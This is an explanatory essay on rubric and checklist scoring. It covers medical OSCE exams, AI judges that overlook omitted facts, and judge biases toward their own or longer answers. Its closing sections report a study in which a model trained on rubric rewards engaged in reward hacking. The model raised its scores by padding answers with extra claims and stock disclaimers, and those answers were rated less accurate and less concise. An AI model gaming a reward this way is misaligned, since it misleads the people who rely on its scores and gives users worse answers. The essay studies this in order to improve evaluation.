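Vital and okay labels can't express some requirements, such as the one mentioned earlier to name any two of seven dishes. If all seven are labelled vital, an answer that names three of them loses more than half its recall, and if all seven are labelled okay, an answer that names none loses nothing.

GAMUT, the benchmark of questions about photographs by Chen and colleagues, solves this by building each rubric in two stages. The rubric first describes a good answer using five types of item:

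- a single fact
- a strict list, where the answer needs every entry
- a flexible list, where it needs enough entries but no particular ones
- a process, where the order of the steps matters
- a relationship between two things, such as how one option compares with another

Fixed rules then turn these items into simple checks for an AI judge. The list of dishes becomes one essential check, that the answer names at least two. It also becomes seven checks in the next tier, one for each dish. A dish outside the list gets no credit, even if it is a valid answer. For a process, the rules add a check that the required steps are in the right order.

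Rubrics for 86% of GAMUT's questions include flexible lists, and 98% have at least one item that isn't a single fact. Chen and colleagues conclude that a flat list of required facts would be wrong for that 98%. It would certainly describe those answers less well, but the percentage doesn't measure how many models would change rank if the judge used a flat list.

GAMUT also gives credit for extras, unlike TREC's original method, where okay nuggets never raised recall. A response that names two of the seven dishes meets the essential requirement but only two of the seven checks in the next tier. If the rubric contained nothing else, the response would get about three-quarters of the marks. Length isn't penalized, so naming the other five dishes would raise the score if the details were right. This makes sense for a benchmark of completeness whose questions call for several paragraphs.

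The separate scores for each tier give a better idea than the overall score of what a model leaves out. These are the results for the five highest-scoring models, as percentages:

| Model | Overall | Essential | Valuable | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 63.9 | 51.9 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
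| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 55.8 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 54.6 | 45.7 | 38.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on essential content but lower on the valuable extras. Claude would drop from third place to fifth if only the extras counted, whereas counting only the essential content would change the order of the 14 models by just one swap near the bottom. The overall ranking therefore depends little on the extras, largely because Chen and colleagues gave essential content 60% of the weight.

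It depends more on which checks are in the essential tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted those placements. A general pool of annotators hadn't been able to improve the drafts, so a small in-house team revised them. The team also checked the facts against web pages, and 94% of the checks cite a source. A source can confirm that a dish comes from Nigeria, but someone still has to decide whether a person who asked how to cook it needs to know that.

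## Do checklists mark experts down for being brief?

Medical schools have had to decide what belongs on a scoring list since the 1970s, when the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) came into use. Candidates move through a series of stations and spend a few minutes on a task at each one, often interviewing an actor who plays a patient while an examiner watches.

The examiner can score the interview with a checklist or a global rating. A checklist contains particular questions and actions, such as "asks about sleep", and the examiner ticks the ones that occur. According to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a panel of experts agrees beforehand on the items it considers essential. A global rating is the examiner's judgement, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, of how well the candidate did overall or on a few broad qualities such as empathy.

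Suppose the actor plays a woman with depression who mentions early on that she wakes at four every morning. One candidate works through a memorised list and asks how she is sleeping. Another has taken in what she said, so he skips that question and asks whether she has thought of harming herself. A strict examiner ticks "asks about sleep" only for the first candidate, although the second was listening better.

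### Experienced doctors with the lowest checklist scores

The best-known evidence that checklists penalise experience comes from psychiatry. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placements), 14 family-practice residents and 14 family physicians. Each person interviewed two actors for 15 minutes apiece. The family physicians scored significantly higher than either other group on global ratings, but significantly lower on checklists.

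*Are rating scales really better than checklists* (Wood and Pugh, 2019) describes a weaker version of the same pattern in an eight-station psychiatry exam from 1998. Residents got higher global ratings than clerks but about the same checklist scores.

The usual explanation is that beginners facing an unfamiliar problem collect as much information as they can, while experienced doctors recognise a familiar illness and ask only what they need to confirm it. Wood and Pugh note that several theories of expertise predict this. According to one, doctors build up "illness scripts", mental pictures of how each disease usually presents, which let them skip steps a novice would go through.

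Exam practice could also have helped the clerks, since a family physician who hasn't taken an OSCE for years has little reason to ask questions just to earn checklist marks. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) cites a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students adapted to the scoring they expected. Those who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and did better on the checklist, while those who expected broader ratings asked more open questions, paid more attention to the relationship with the patient and did better on the ratings.

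The global ratings aren't neutral either. An examiner may rate someone higher for sounding assured, and experienced doctors probably sound assured. The 1999 results show that the two formats reward different things, but they don't prove that the global rating was the one that measured competence.

### What the recordings showed

In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) classified everything the participants said in video recordings of the interviews. All three groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, which is over 90 in a 15-minute interview. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'.

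So the family physicians were hardly brief. For every 100 utterances, they asked nine fewer questions than the clerks did. The third of their utterances that weren't questions included empathic comments, information for the patient and summaries of what they had heard. A summary such as "so you've been low since the spring, and you're barely sleeping" gives the patient a chance to correct a misunderstanding, but it gets no marks on a checklist that counts only questions. Hodges and colleagues recommended giving credit for these contributions, and for the order and organisation of the questions.

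Even this difference is uncertain. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the marks of expertise were too subtle to count and classify. The recordings also don't show that the physicians left questions out because they had already worked out the answers. This could plausibly explain their low checklist scores, but the explanation rests more on theories of expertise than on what the researchers observed.

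### The reply from internal medicine

Wood and Pugh doubted that two psychiatry stations could support a general rule about checklists. They analysed three years of an annual exam for internal-medicine residents at the University of Ottawa. Each year the exam had nine new stations, and 73 to 86 residents in their first to fourth year of specialist training took it. Examiners filled in both a checklist and rating scales for each station.

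At just one of the 27 stations, ratings rose with each year of training while checklist scores stayed flat, as they would if checklists couldn't detect growing expertise. At 13 stations, both scores rose equally.

At about half of the stations, however, neither score rose with training. Those stations can't show which format is better at detecting expertise, so the tally is 13 stations to one. That is still a clear result, but most of it comes from tasks unlike the psychiatric interviews in the 1999 study. Scores rose at 10 of the 12 "structured oral" stations, where residents show how they would approach a problem, including the diagnosis and treatment plan. They rose at only 3 of the 12 physical examination stations and at none of the 3 communication stations. The study therefore provides little evidence about psychiatric interviews.

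Wood and Pugh also acknowledge that the same examiner completed both forms, so one score could have influenced the other. An examiner who has just ticked most of a checklist may be reluctant to give a poor overall rating.

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies of simulated procedures such as surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation, each of which used both formats to measure the same skill. The checklists averaged 19 items and the global rating scales six. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average agreement between raters was 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings, so neither format was clearly more objective. Trainees' global ratings were more consistent from one station to another than their checklist scores, but Ilgen and colleagues suspect this is partly because each station had its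 own checklist, while nearly all the studies used the same rating scale throughout.

Checklists and rating scales usually separated junior from senior trainees about equally well. Wood and Pugh counted 25 studies that found no difference, seven that favoured rating scales and two that favoured checklists. But half of the 45 studies had 27 participants or fewer, and a study that small could easily miss a moderate difference. In 39 of the 45, the same rater filled in both forms. Nearly all of the studies were about technical skills, so Ilgen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to tasks that depend on thinking or communication.

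### Examiners who couldn't agree on the ticks

The review reports average agreement, but agreement differs greatly between exams. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014), eight experienced raters watched videos of the same 22 residents treating a simulated emergency. The checklist had only about eight critical decisions per case, such as recognising a blocked airway, and raters marked whether the resident had made each one correctly and in time.

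Dankbaar and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the candidates:

reliability = candidate variance / (candidate variance + rater variance + residual variance)

| What the raters scored | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: decision correct | 0.30 | 13 |
| Checklist: decision timely | 0.39 | 5 |
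| Clinical competence, six rating scales | 0.49 | 4 |
| Communication, three rating scales | 0.27 | 13 |
| Overall performance, one rating scale | 0.50 | 4 |

The checklist may have done poorly partly because most candidates did nearly everything on it. The original examiners had given the residents taking the course averages of 92% and 96% in the two cases that the raters saw on video. Under the formula, reliability falls when candidates differ less, even if raters disagree no more than before. If rater and residual variance add up to 2, for example, reliability is 0.50 when candidate variance is 2 and 0.33 when it is 1. But the video raters were stricter and gave the 22 residents an average of 82%, so similarity between candidates is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

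Discussions with the raters suggested another reason. They disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. They included surgeons, anaesthetists, intensive-care specialists and emergency physicians, and Dankbaar and colleagues think these different backgrounds led to the disagreement. If so, raters' expectations affected their scores even though someone else had written the list and they only had to answer yes or no. A rater who considers an item unimportant may tick it after a half-hearted attempt that a colleague would not accept.

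Dankbaar and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that rating scales should replace checklists in general, because their communication scales were less reliable than the checklist. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* doesn't support it either. It found a reliability above 0.9 with both formats when raters scored simulated emergencies with children. Its explanation is that either format can work if the developers design and test the form carefully and train the raters.

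### Why do the results differ?

The studies tested people at different career stages. The doctors who did badly on the 1999 checklist had finished their training, whereas Wood and Pugh compared only residents. Checklist scores could rise during training, as people learn to cover the essentials, then fall once they no longer go through every step. In Mahmoud's study, checklist scores and broader ratings correlated at 0.858, but all 71 candidates were final-year students, so the correlation can't be used to predict how experienced doctors would have scored.

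But experience doesn't always lower checklist scores. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, asked 45 doctors to scan the same healthy man's heart with ultrasound. The consultants were the fastest, with a median of 17 minutes, compared with 22 for cardiology residents and 35 for interns who had just had four hours of instruction. The consultants also had the highest median checklist score, 307 out of 440, compared with 264 for the residents and 110 for the interns. The rater didn't know who had made each scan.

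This checklist measured quality as well as completeness. It graded several aspects of each image from 1 to 5 and gave 0 for a missing image. National guidelines also called for every image on the checklist, so the consultants had no good reason to skip any. They could save time by working faster without leaving anything out.

| Study | People compared | What the checklist scored | Checklist scores with more experience |
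|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges and colleagues, 1999 | students, residents, family physicians | yes-or-no items, in cases designed for students | lower for family physicians |
| Wood and Pugh | residents in years 1 to 4 | key features of difficult cases | higher at 13 of 27 stations |
| Nielsen and colleagues | interns, residents, consultants | quality of every required image | higher |

The choice of items probably matters more than the range of experience. Wood and Pugh say that checklists have become less exhaustive since 1999 and now tend to focus on the key features of a case, as theirs did. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, had four clinicians pick, from lists of about 20 items per case, those that help distinguish between possible diagnoses. For a patient with chest pain, asking whether it gets worse with exercise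 would be such an item, while asking about childhood illnesses would mostly show thoroughness. An experienced doctor is less likely to leave out the first question than the second. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite earlier research on physical examinations in which the shorter kind of list gave more generalisable scores, which depend less on the particular conditions of the test.

The difficulty of the cases may have contributed too. The 1999 cases were at the level of clinical clerks, so a family physician may have needed few questions to reach a diagnosis. Wood and Pugh's stations were hard enough for fourth-year residents.

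For a checklist to be reliable, raters have to agree on what counts as meeting each item. The emergency-care exam showed that choosing important items isn't enough.

Global ratings depend even more on the examiner, who has to recognise good practice when it doesn't follow the expected steps. The raters were physicians in 34 of the 45 studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, so the good results for global ratings come mostly from people who could do the task themselves. A rater who doesn't know the subject would have to rely on signs such as confidence or length, and may be better off with a checklist. But as Ilgen and colleagues point out, writing the checklist also takes subjective judgement, so an expert's opinions still affect the score.

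### Does this apply to written answers?

Anyone who scores written answers can learn from these exams to list what affects the outcome instead of everything a thorough person might mention. Some rubrics for written answers also reward thoroughness. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* criticises a clinical rubric that gives an abdominal CT scan the same single point as screening for food insecurity. Yes-or-no criteria for AI responses can have the same weakness. But the comparison with doctors is limited, because the reader of a written answer can use only what is on the page. A doctor who doesn't ask about sleep may already know the answer, in which case the patient loses nothing. A chemist who recommends an acidic descaler without mentioning the bleach already in the toilet may understand the danger, but the person who asked could still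 mix the two.

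## Can AI judges tell what is missing?

An AI judge that reads the advice to use an acidic descaler should notice that the warning about bleach is missing, and ignore the absence of optional extras such as a choice of brands. There is good evidence that AI judges overlook omissions, though much of it comes from older models or from clinical notes. There is less evidence that they mark answers down for lacking points that appear in the judge's own answer.

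### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on a very easy version of the task. Each model saw an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged an F1 of 71.2%, but only 30.9% on code.

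The researchers also had three of the models look for added lines. In another test, they put a marker in the text wherever a line was missing. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Text | Lines deleted | Lines deleted, gaps marked | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | poems | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | code | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | poems | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
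| GPT-4.1 mini | code | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | poems | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | code | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on other parts of a text. A model can attend to an added line, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. The markers provide that position, and they raised every score.

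That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many gaps there are and where, which would help anyone. The comparison with added lines is also uneven, because the added lines were about Harry Potter and the prompt said so. A model could have found them without looking at the original.

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But judging answers to open questions is harder, because the judge has no complete version to compare the response with.

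### Clinical notes with one planted error

Fox and colleagues used newer models and a more realistic task. Their main judge, GPT-5.4, read the transcript of a medical consultation and assessed a clinical note about it. They also ran some of the tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the test set and the prompts, so others can check the results.

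They started with notes that language models had corrected against the transcripts, then made copies with exactly one error each. This gave them 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed one. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered fact. The main results use 495 of the pairs.

The judge scored the two notes in each pair separately, and the researchers calculated how often the flawed note got the lower score:

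paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed note lower + 0.5 × ties) / all pairs

A judge that can't tell the notes apart gets a paired discrimination of 0.5. One design gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315, or 0.585.

The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three two-way choices. The judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked that nothing important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times with the results combined.

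| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, missing facts | Flagged, notes with an omission | Flagged, clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
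| support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was far better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones. Nobody had asked the judge that scored 0.500 to look for omissions, but even the four designs with instructions to check completeness scored only 0.539 to 0.634.

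In practice a judge sees one note and has no clean copy to compare it with, so the last two columns matter more. Judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of the clean ones. Judges that gave scores flagged hardly any notes.

Of the 293 notes with an omission, 57 still stated the omitted fact in full elsewhere and 86 contained a fragment of it. The best design scored 0.690 when the fact was completely gone and 0.526 when the note still stated it in full. Passing a note that still states the fact may not be a mistake, but the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a hurried doctor might not see it.

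Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. When it gave a single score for support and completeness, it reached 0.683 for missing facts and flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission, compared with 2.1% of the clean notes. This may be partly because Gemini can't run without reasoning, whereas GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off. On a subset of the notes, turning it on raised GPT-5.4's paired discrimination for omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. The near-chance results therefore apply to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but the gap between missing and added facts appeared with both models and didn't close when GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer.

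Other recent work mostly agrees. According to Fox and colleagues, AI reviewers in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* caught wrong items inserted into an answer key six to seven times as often as they caught missing ones. They also cite *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), in which AI judges did little or no better than chance at assessing whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. A mental-health study they cite found the opposite pattern, but it used a different task and measure.

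People may not share the imbalance. In an experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients, also cited by the Composo researchers, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. Omission neglect would lead us to expect them to miss more of the omissions, but a doctor probably has a fair idea of what such a message should contain.

### Telling the judge to look harder

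The eight designs already include three possible remedies. On average, asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on missing facts by 0.052, asking for a score instead of a verdict raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. None of the three made the judge useful on single notes.

Rewording the instructions helped in one case. The prompt for Composo's production judge said "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that statement changed little, but adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share of flawed notes the judge caught from 13.1% to 25.6%. It flagged 12.1% of clean notes with all three wordings, which is too many for it to be much use.

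The researchers also tried a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The improvements disappeared on consultations that the program hadn't used. For example, a new prompt for checking individual facts beat the original by 5.2 percentage points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse on 47 others.

A side experiment shows that asking an AI judge to look for omissions can lead it to flag more texts that have no errors. The experiment used short medical texts that doctors had labelled as either error-free or containing one wrong statement. None had a planted omission, and the judge had no transcript or other source to check them against. When the prompt also asked whether the text was complete, the judge flagged 72.9% of the error-free texts, up from 52.8%. It also caught more of the wrong statements,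 but was no better at telling the two kinds of text apart.

Without a source, the judge couldn't have identified what was missing. It may have faulted the texts for lacking things such texts could include, much as rater B faulted the chicken answer for not mentioning leftovers. But the published figures don't show why it faulted them, and the longer instruction may instead have made it stricter about everything.

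### Listing the facts first

The judge did much better when it had a list to check. The researchers' program works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates, facts that the transcript doesn't support and facts that a note wouldn't normally record. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
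3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. A second check looks again for any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The program flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

A prompt from one of the optimisation runs does something similar in a single call, telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It worked poorly at first because the judge had to answer before it could carry out those steps. With reasoning turned on, the judge caught more flawed notes than the four-step program did, for about a tenth of the price.

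| Method | Flagged, notes with an omission | Flagged, clean notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Four-step program, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call that lists facts first, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Four-step program, any critical or supporting fact absent | 59.0% | 35.7% |
| Unedited list of about 62 facts, any not fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |

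Even the single call misses 63 of every 100 notes with an omission. The checks in the last two rows catch more, but only by failing many notes that have nothing wrong. A good clinical note leaves out many true things the patient said, so a judge that requires all of them will fail almost every note. The same kind of check can therefore be too lenient or far too strict, depending on which facts it requires.

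How the program combines the verdicts also matters. If it averages them into a recall score, clean notes average 95.3% and notes with an omission average 92.9%, because one missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the score. A developer who looks only at average recall could easily overlook a missing allergy. On a subset of the notes, a cut-off based on the recall score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

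Giving the judge the list raised its paired discrimination on omissions only from 0.570 to 0.634 when it still gave one overall score. Discrimination reached 0.786 when the judge had to give a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list. But the four-step program was poor at noticing added or altered facts, scoring only 0.661, because an invented fact may not affect anything on the list. It therefore needs a separate check for false statements.

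### How far can these results be trusted?

The researchers created the omissions by listing facts from transcripts, which could give an unfair advantage to a judge that does the same. In response, they cite a physician who reviewed ten notes on which the program and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which judge had said what, the physician sided with the program all ten times. That is encouraging, but the physician is one of the paper's authors. The physician also graded ten facts whose absence had led the program to flag a note. The physician considered all ten clinically important, but at first agreed that only one was critical, and raised that to six after a second look that wasn't blind.

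The results also changed on real notes from commercial AI scribes. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The program flagged 51.7% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit had missed.

After the researchers reset its threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so it trailed by much less than it had on the planted errors. Real notes often have several faults, which presumably gives an ordinary judge more chances to detect one.

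### Who decides which facts are critical?

Clinicians' own notes would be a natural source for the list, but as mentioned earlier, all 98 that Fox and colleagues audited disagreed materially with their transcripts. This is less striking than it sounds, because the auditor was a language model applying a strict standard, and one of the two collections consists of deliberately terse summaries. Still, 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies in that collection, more than six per note, counted as critical under a written rubric. A judge that used these notes as its list would overlook many omissions and penalise some correct statements.

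Models also disagree about importance. Two successive versions of one model graded how much it would matter if a note got each of 171 details wrong. They chose the same grade for 66% of the details, but two graders who both use one grade very often will agree a lot by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it was 0.177, the figure mentioned earlier in rounded form, which implies that luck alone would have given about 58.7% agreement:

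(0.660 − 0.587) / (1 − 0.587) = 0.177

Most of the disagreement was in one direction. One version graded 52 details as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical. A judge based on the second version would have failed notes that a judge based on the first would have passed, even though both versions found the same facts missing.

With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. One of the rubric's criteria is whether the next clinician would do something different if the error were left uncorrected. But the researchers acknowledge that the rubric was not the only change, because the 0.662 comes from two models of different families grading 683 details. In a test closer to the original, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, and that range is probably a fairer guide to how much the rubric helped.

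Agreement also doesn't make the grades right. One model family graded 64% of the same set of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it, so the rubric made it stricter as well as more consistent. An independent clinician later applied the rubric to 12 findings from the audit of commercial scribes, and gave nine the same grade and three a neighbouring grade.

### When the judge writes its own answer first

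Someone scoring chatbot answers usually has no transcript to take a list from. Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer first and can use that as its list.

Early research suggests why this is sensible for problems with one right answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 into misjudging an elementary maths problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. In 20 judgements on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when prompted to reason step by step, and 3 times when given a reference solution.

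These numbers are tiny and come from a model that is long out of date. They count only wrong answers that the judge accepted, so they don't show whether it also began to reject right ones.

On open questions, the judge may treat optional points in its own answer as requirements. It may also borrow points from the responses if it can see them when it writes that answer.

Both Arena-Hard and the clinical program produce a list before the verdict, which is probably a good way to stop a judge from overlooking omissions. The clinical program's list comes from the transcript, though, so the judge can't require a fact that nobody mentioned in the consultation. In Arena-Hard, the judge can require whatever it tends to include in its own answers to such questions.

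It isn't clear how often that happens. Yorke's experiment with Arena-Hard's instructions, described earlier, didn't separate deductions for omissions from other reasons for a verdict, and Zheng and colleagues studied wrong answers, not incomplete ones.

A developer could run a cleaner test with little effort by having the judge compare the same two chicken responses many times, giving it a different correct answer to use as its own each time. One answer would mention leftovers and another where to measure. If the judge tends to prefer whichever response matches the supplied answer, the optional points in that answer are influencing the verdict. The developer could then repeat the test with a response that lacks something essential, to see whether having an answer to compare with also helps the judge catch real faults.

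### Favouring its own answers, and longer ones

Self-written answers could also help explain self-preference in AI judges. A model that mentions leftovers when it answers a user will probably mention them when it writes an answer as a judge. Its own response would then seem to have fewer gaps than anyone else's when the judge compares them with that answer.

Zheng and colleagues thought their 2023 data were too limited to show whether AI judges favour their own answers. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the 2026 study of medical answers mentioned earlier, provides stronger evidence that judges do. But a judge could favour its own answers for their wording or tone, so these results don't show that omissions contribute to this preference.

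An AI judge that prefers longer answers can also appear to be rewarding completeness. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 insert a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added no new information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged 91.3% of the longer answers better than the originals, while GPT-4 did so for 8.7%.

All three judges are now obsolete, and the test covers only repetition. A judge that gives no extra credit for a repeated list could still reward every harmless new fact. That is the more likely problem with modern chatbots, whose longer answers usually add something new.

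A judge can prefer longer answers and still overlook omissions. Deleting an allergy shortens a clinical note by only a few words, so a judge that notices large differences in length might well give both versions the same score. The clinical judges also saw one note at a time, whereas Arena-Hard's judge sees two responses together. Like a human rater comparing two responses, it may notice that one lacks a detail because the other has it. This could help it catch a missing warning, but could equally lead it to penalise a response for leaving out unnecessary details that the other includes.

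## What do models learn from scores that reward inclusion?

An AI judge that favours fuller answers produces a misleading ranking. Training a model on that judge's scores also teaches the model to write fuller answers, whether or not users want them.

Models usually learn from scores through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. No program can score advice about a child's fever, so many developers now have an AI judge score such answers against a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting quality into separate criteria makes answers like these practical to check.

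### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, and the AI judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of these verdicts. Developers usually divide it by the total weight, which keeps it between 0 and 1:

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

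Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Some rubrics also give negative weights to unwanted content.

A rubric for the chicken question might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives 165 °F | 5 |
| Says to measure in the thickest part | 3 |
| Says to put leftovers in the fridge | 2 |

The response "165 °F (74 °C), measured in the thickest part" earns 8 of 10 points, or 0.8. Adding a sentence about leftovers raises the reward to 1.0. Adding the dangerous claim "Chicken is safe once it is no longer pink" instead would leave it at 0.8. A new sentence can only raise the reward or leave it unchanged, unless it undoes something the response already got right.

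A fourth criterion, "makes no false claims", with a weight of 1, would help only a little. The original response would then score 9/11, or 0.82. Adding both the advice on leftovers and the false claim about colour would bring it to 10/11, or 0.91, so the worse answer would still score higher. Further false claims would not lower the score, because the verdict on the fourth criterion would already be "no".

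Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eat Your Precision* that this kind of reward essentially measures recall. The rubric lists the expected content, and training teaches the model to cover it.

That content often comes from a single answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), whose method later papers treat as standard, includes a prompt for a language model that writes rubrics. The model gets the question and a reference answer, and sorts its criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall. The prompt describes the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive" and suggests an optional criterion about conciseness where brevity matters. But if the reference for the chicken question includes the mistaken resting time, the rubric probably will too, and a model trained with that rubric will learn to mention it. Answers also earn points for meeting optional criteria, as they do for extras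 in GAMUT.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how training on such scores affects a model. "Reward hacking" means raising the training score while getting worse at what the score is supposed to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub, a large public collection of machine-written rubrics. In the run most relevant here, the training judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of criteria, so a weak judge can't explain much of the result.

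The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
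| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is responsible. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which a response meets by containing something, and absence-based ones, which it meets by avoiding something. (Their absence-based group also includes general checks that the answer is correct.)

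| Rubrics | Weight on presence-based criteria | Weight on absence-based criteria |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| HealthBench | 76.1% | 22.5% |

During training, the share of presence-based criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the panel rated the trained model's answers slightly less safe. A stock disclaimer is easy to add to any medical answer and doesn't make the rest of it safer.

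Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training and found that answers which met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.525) and to contain more false claims (0.204). Meeting these criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.008), which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims. Meeting absence-based criteria had no relation to length.

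### Why the lists are lopsided

Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. Someone writing a rubric for the chicken question can name the temperature, the place to measure it and a few other points in a minute. But a bad answer could give the wrong temperature and the wrong place to measure it, invent a government rule, or put six paragraphs about marinades before the number. The rubric writer can add a general criterion against errors or padding, but it is then one item among many.

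A rubric gives the judge the list it needs to spot omissions, but it mostly rewards whatever its author thought to list.

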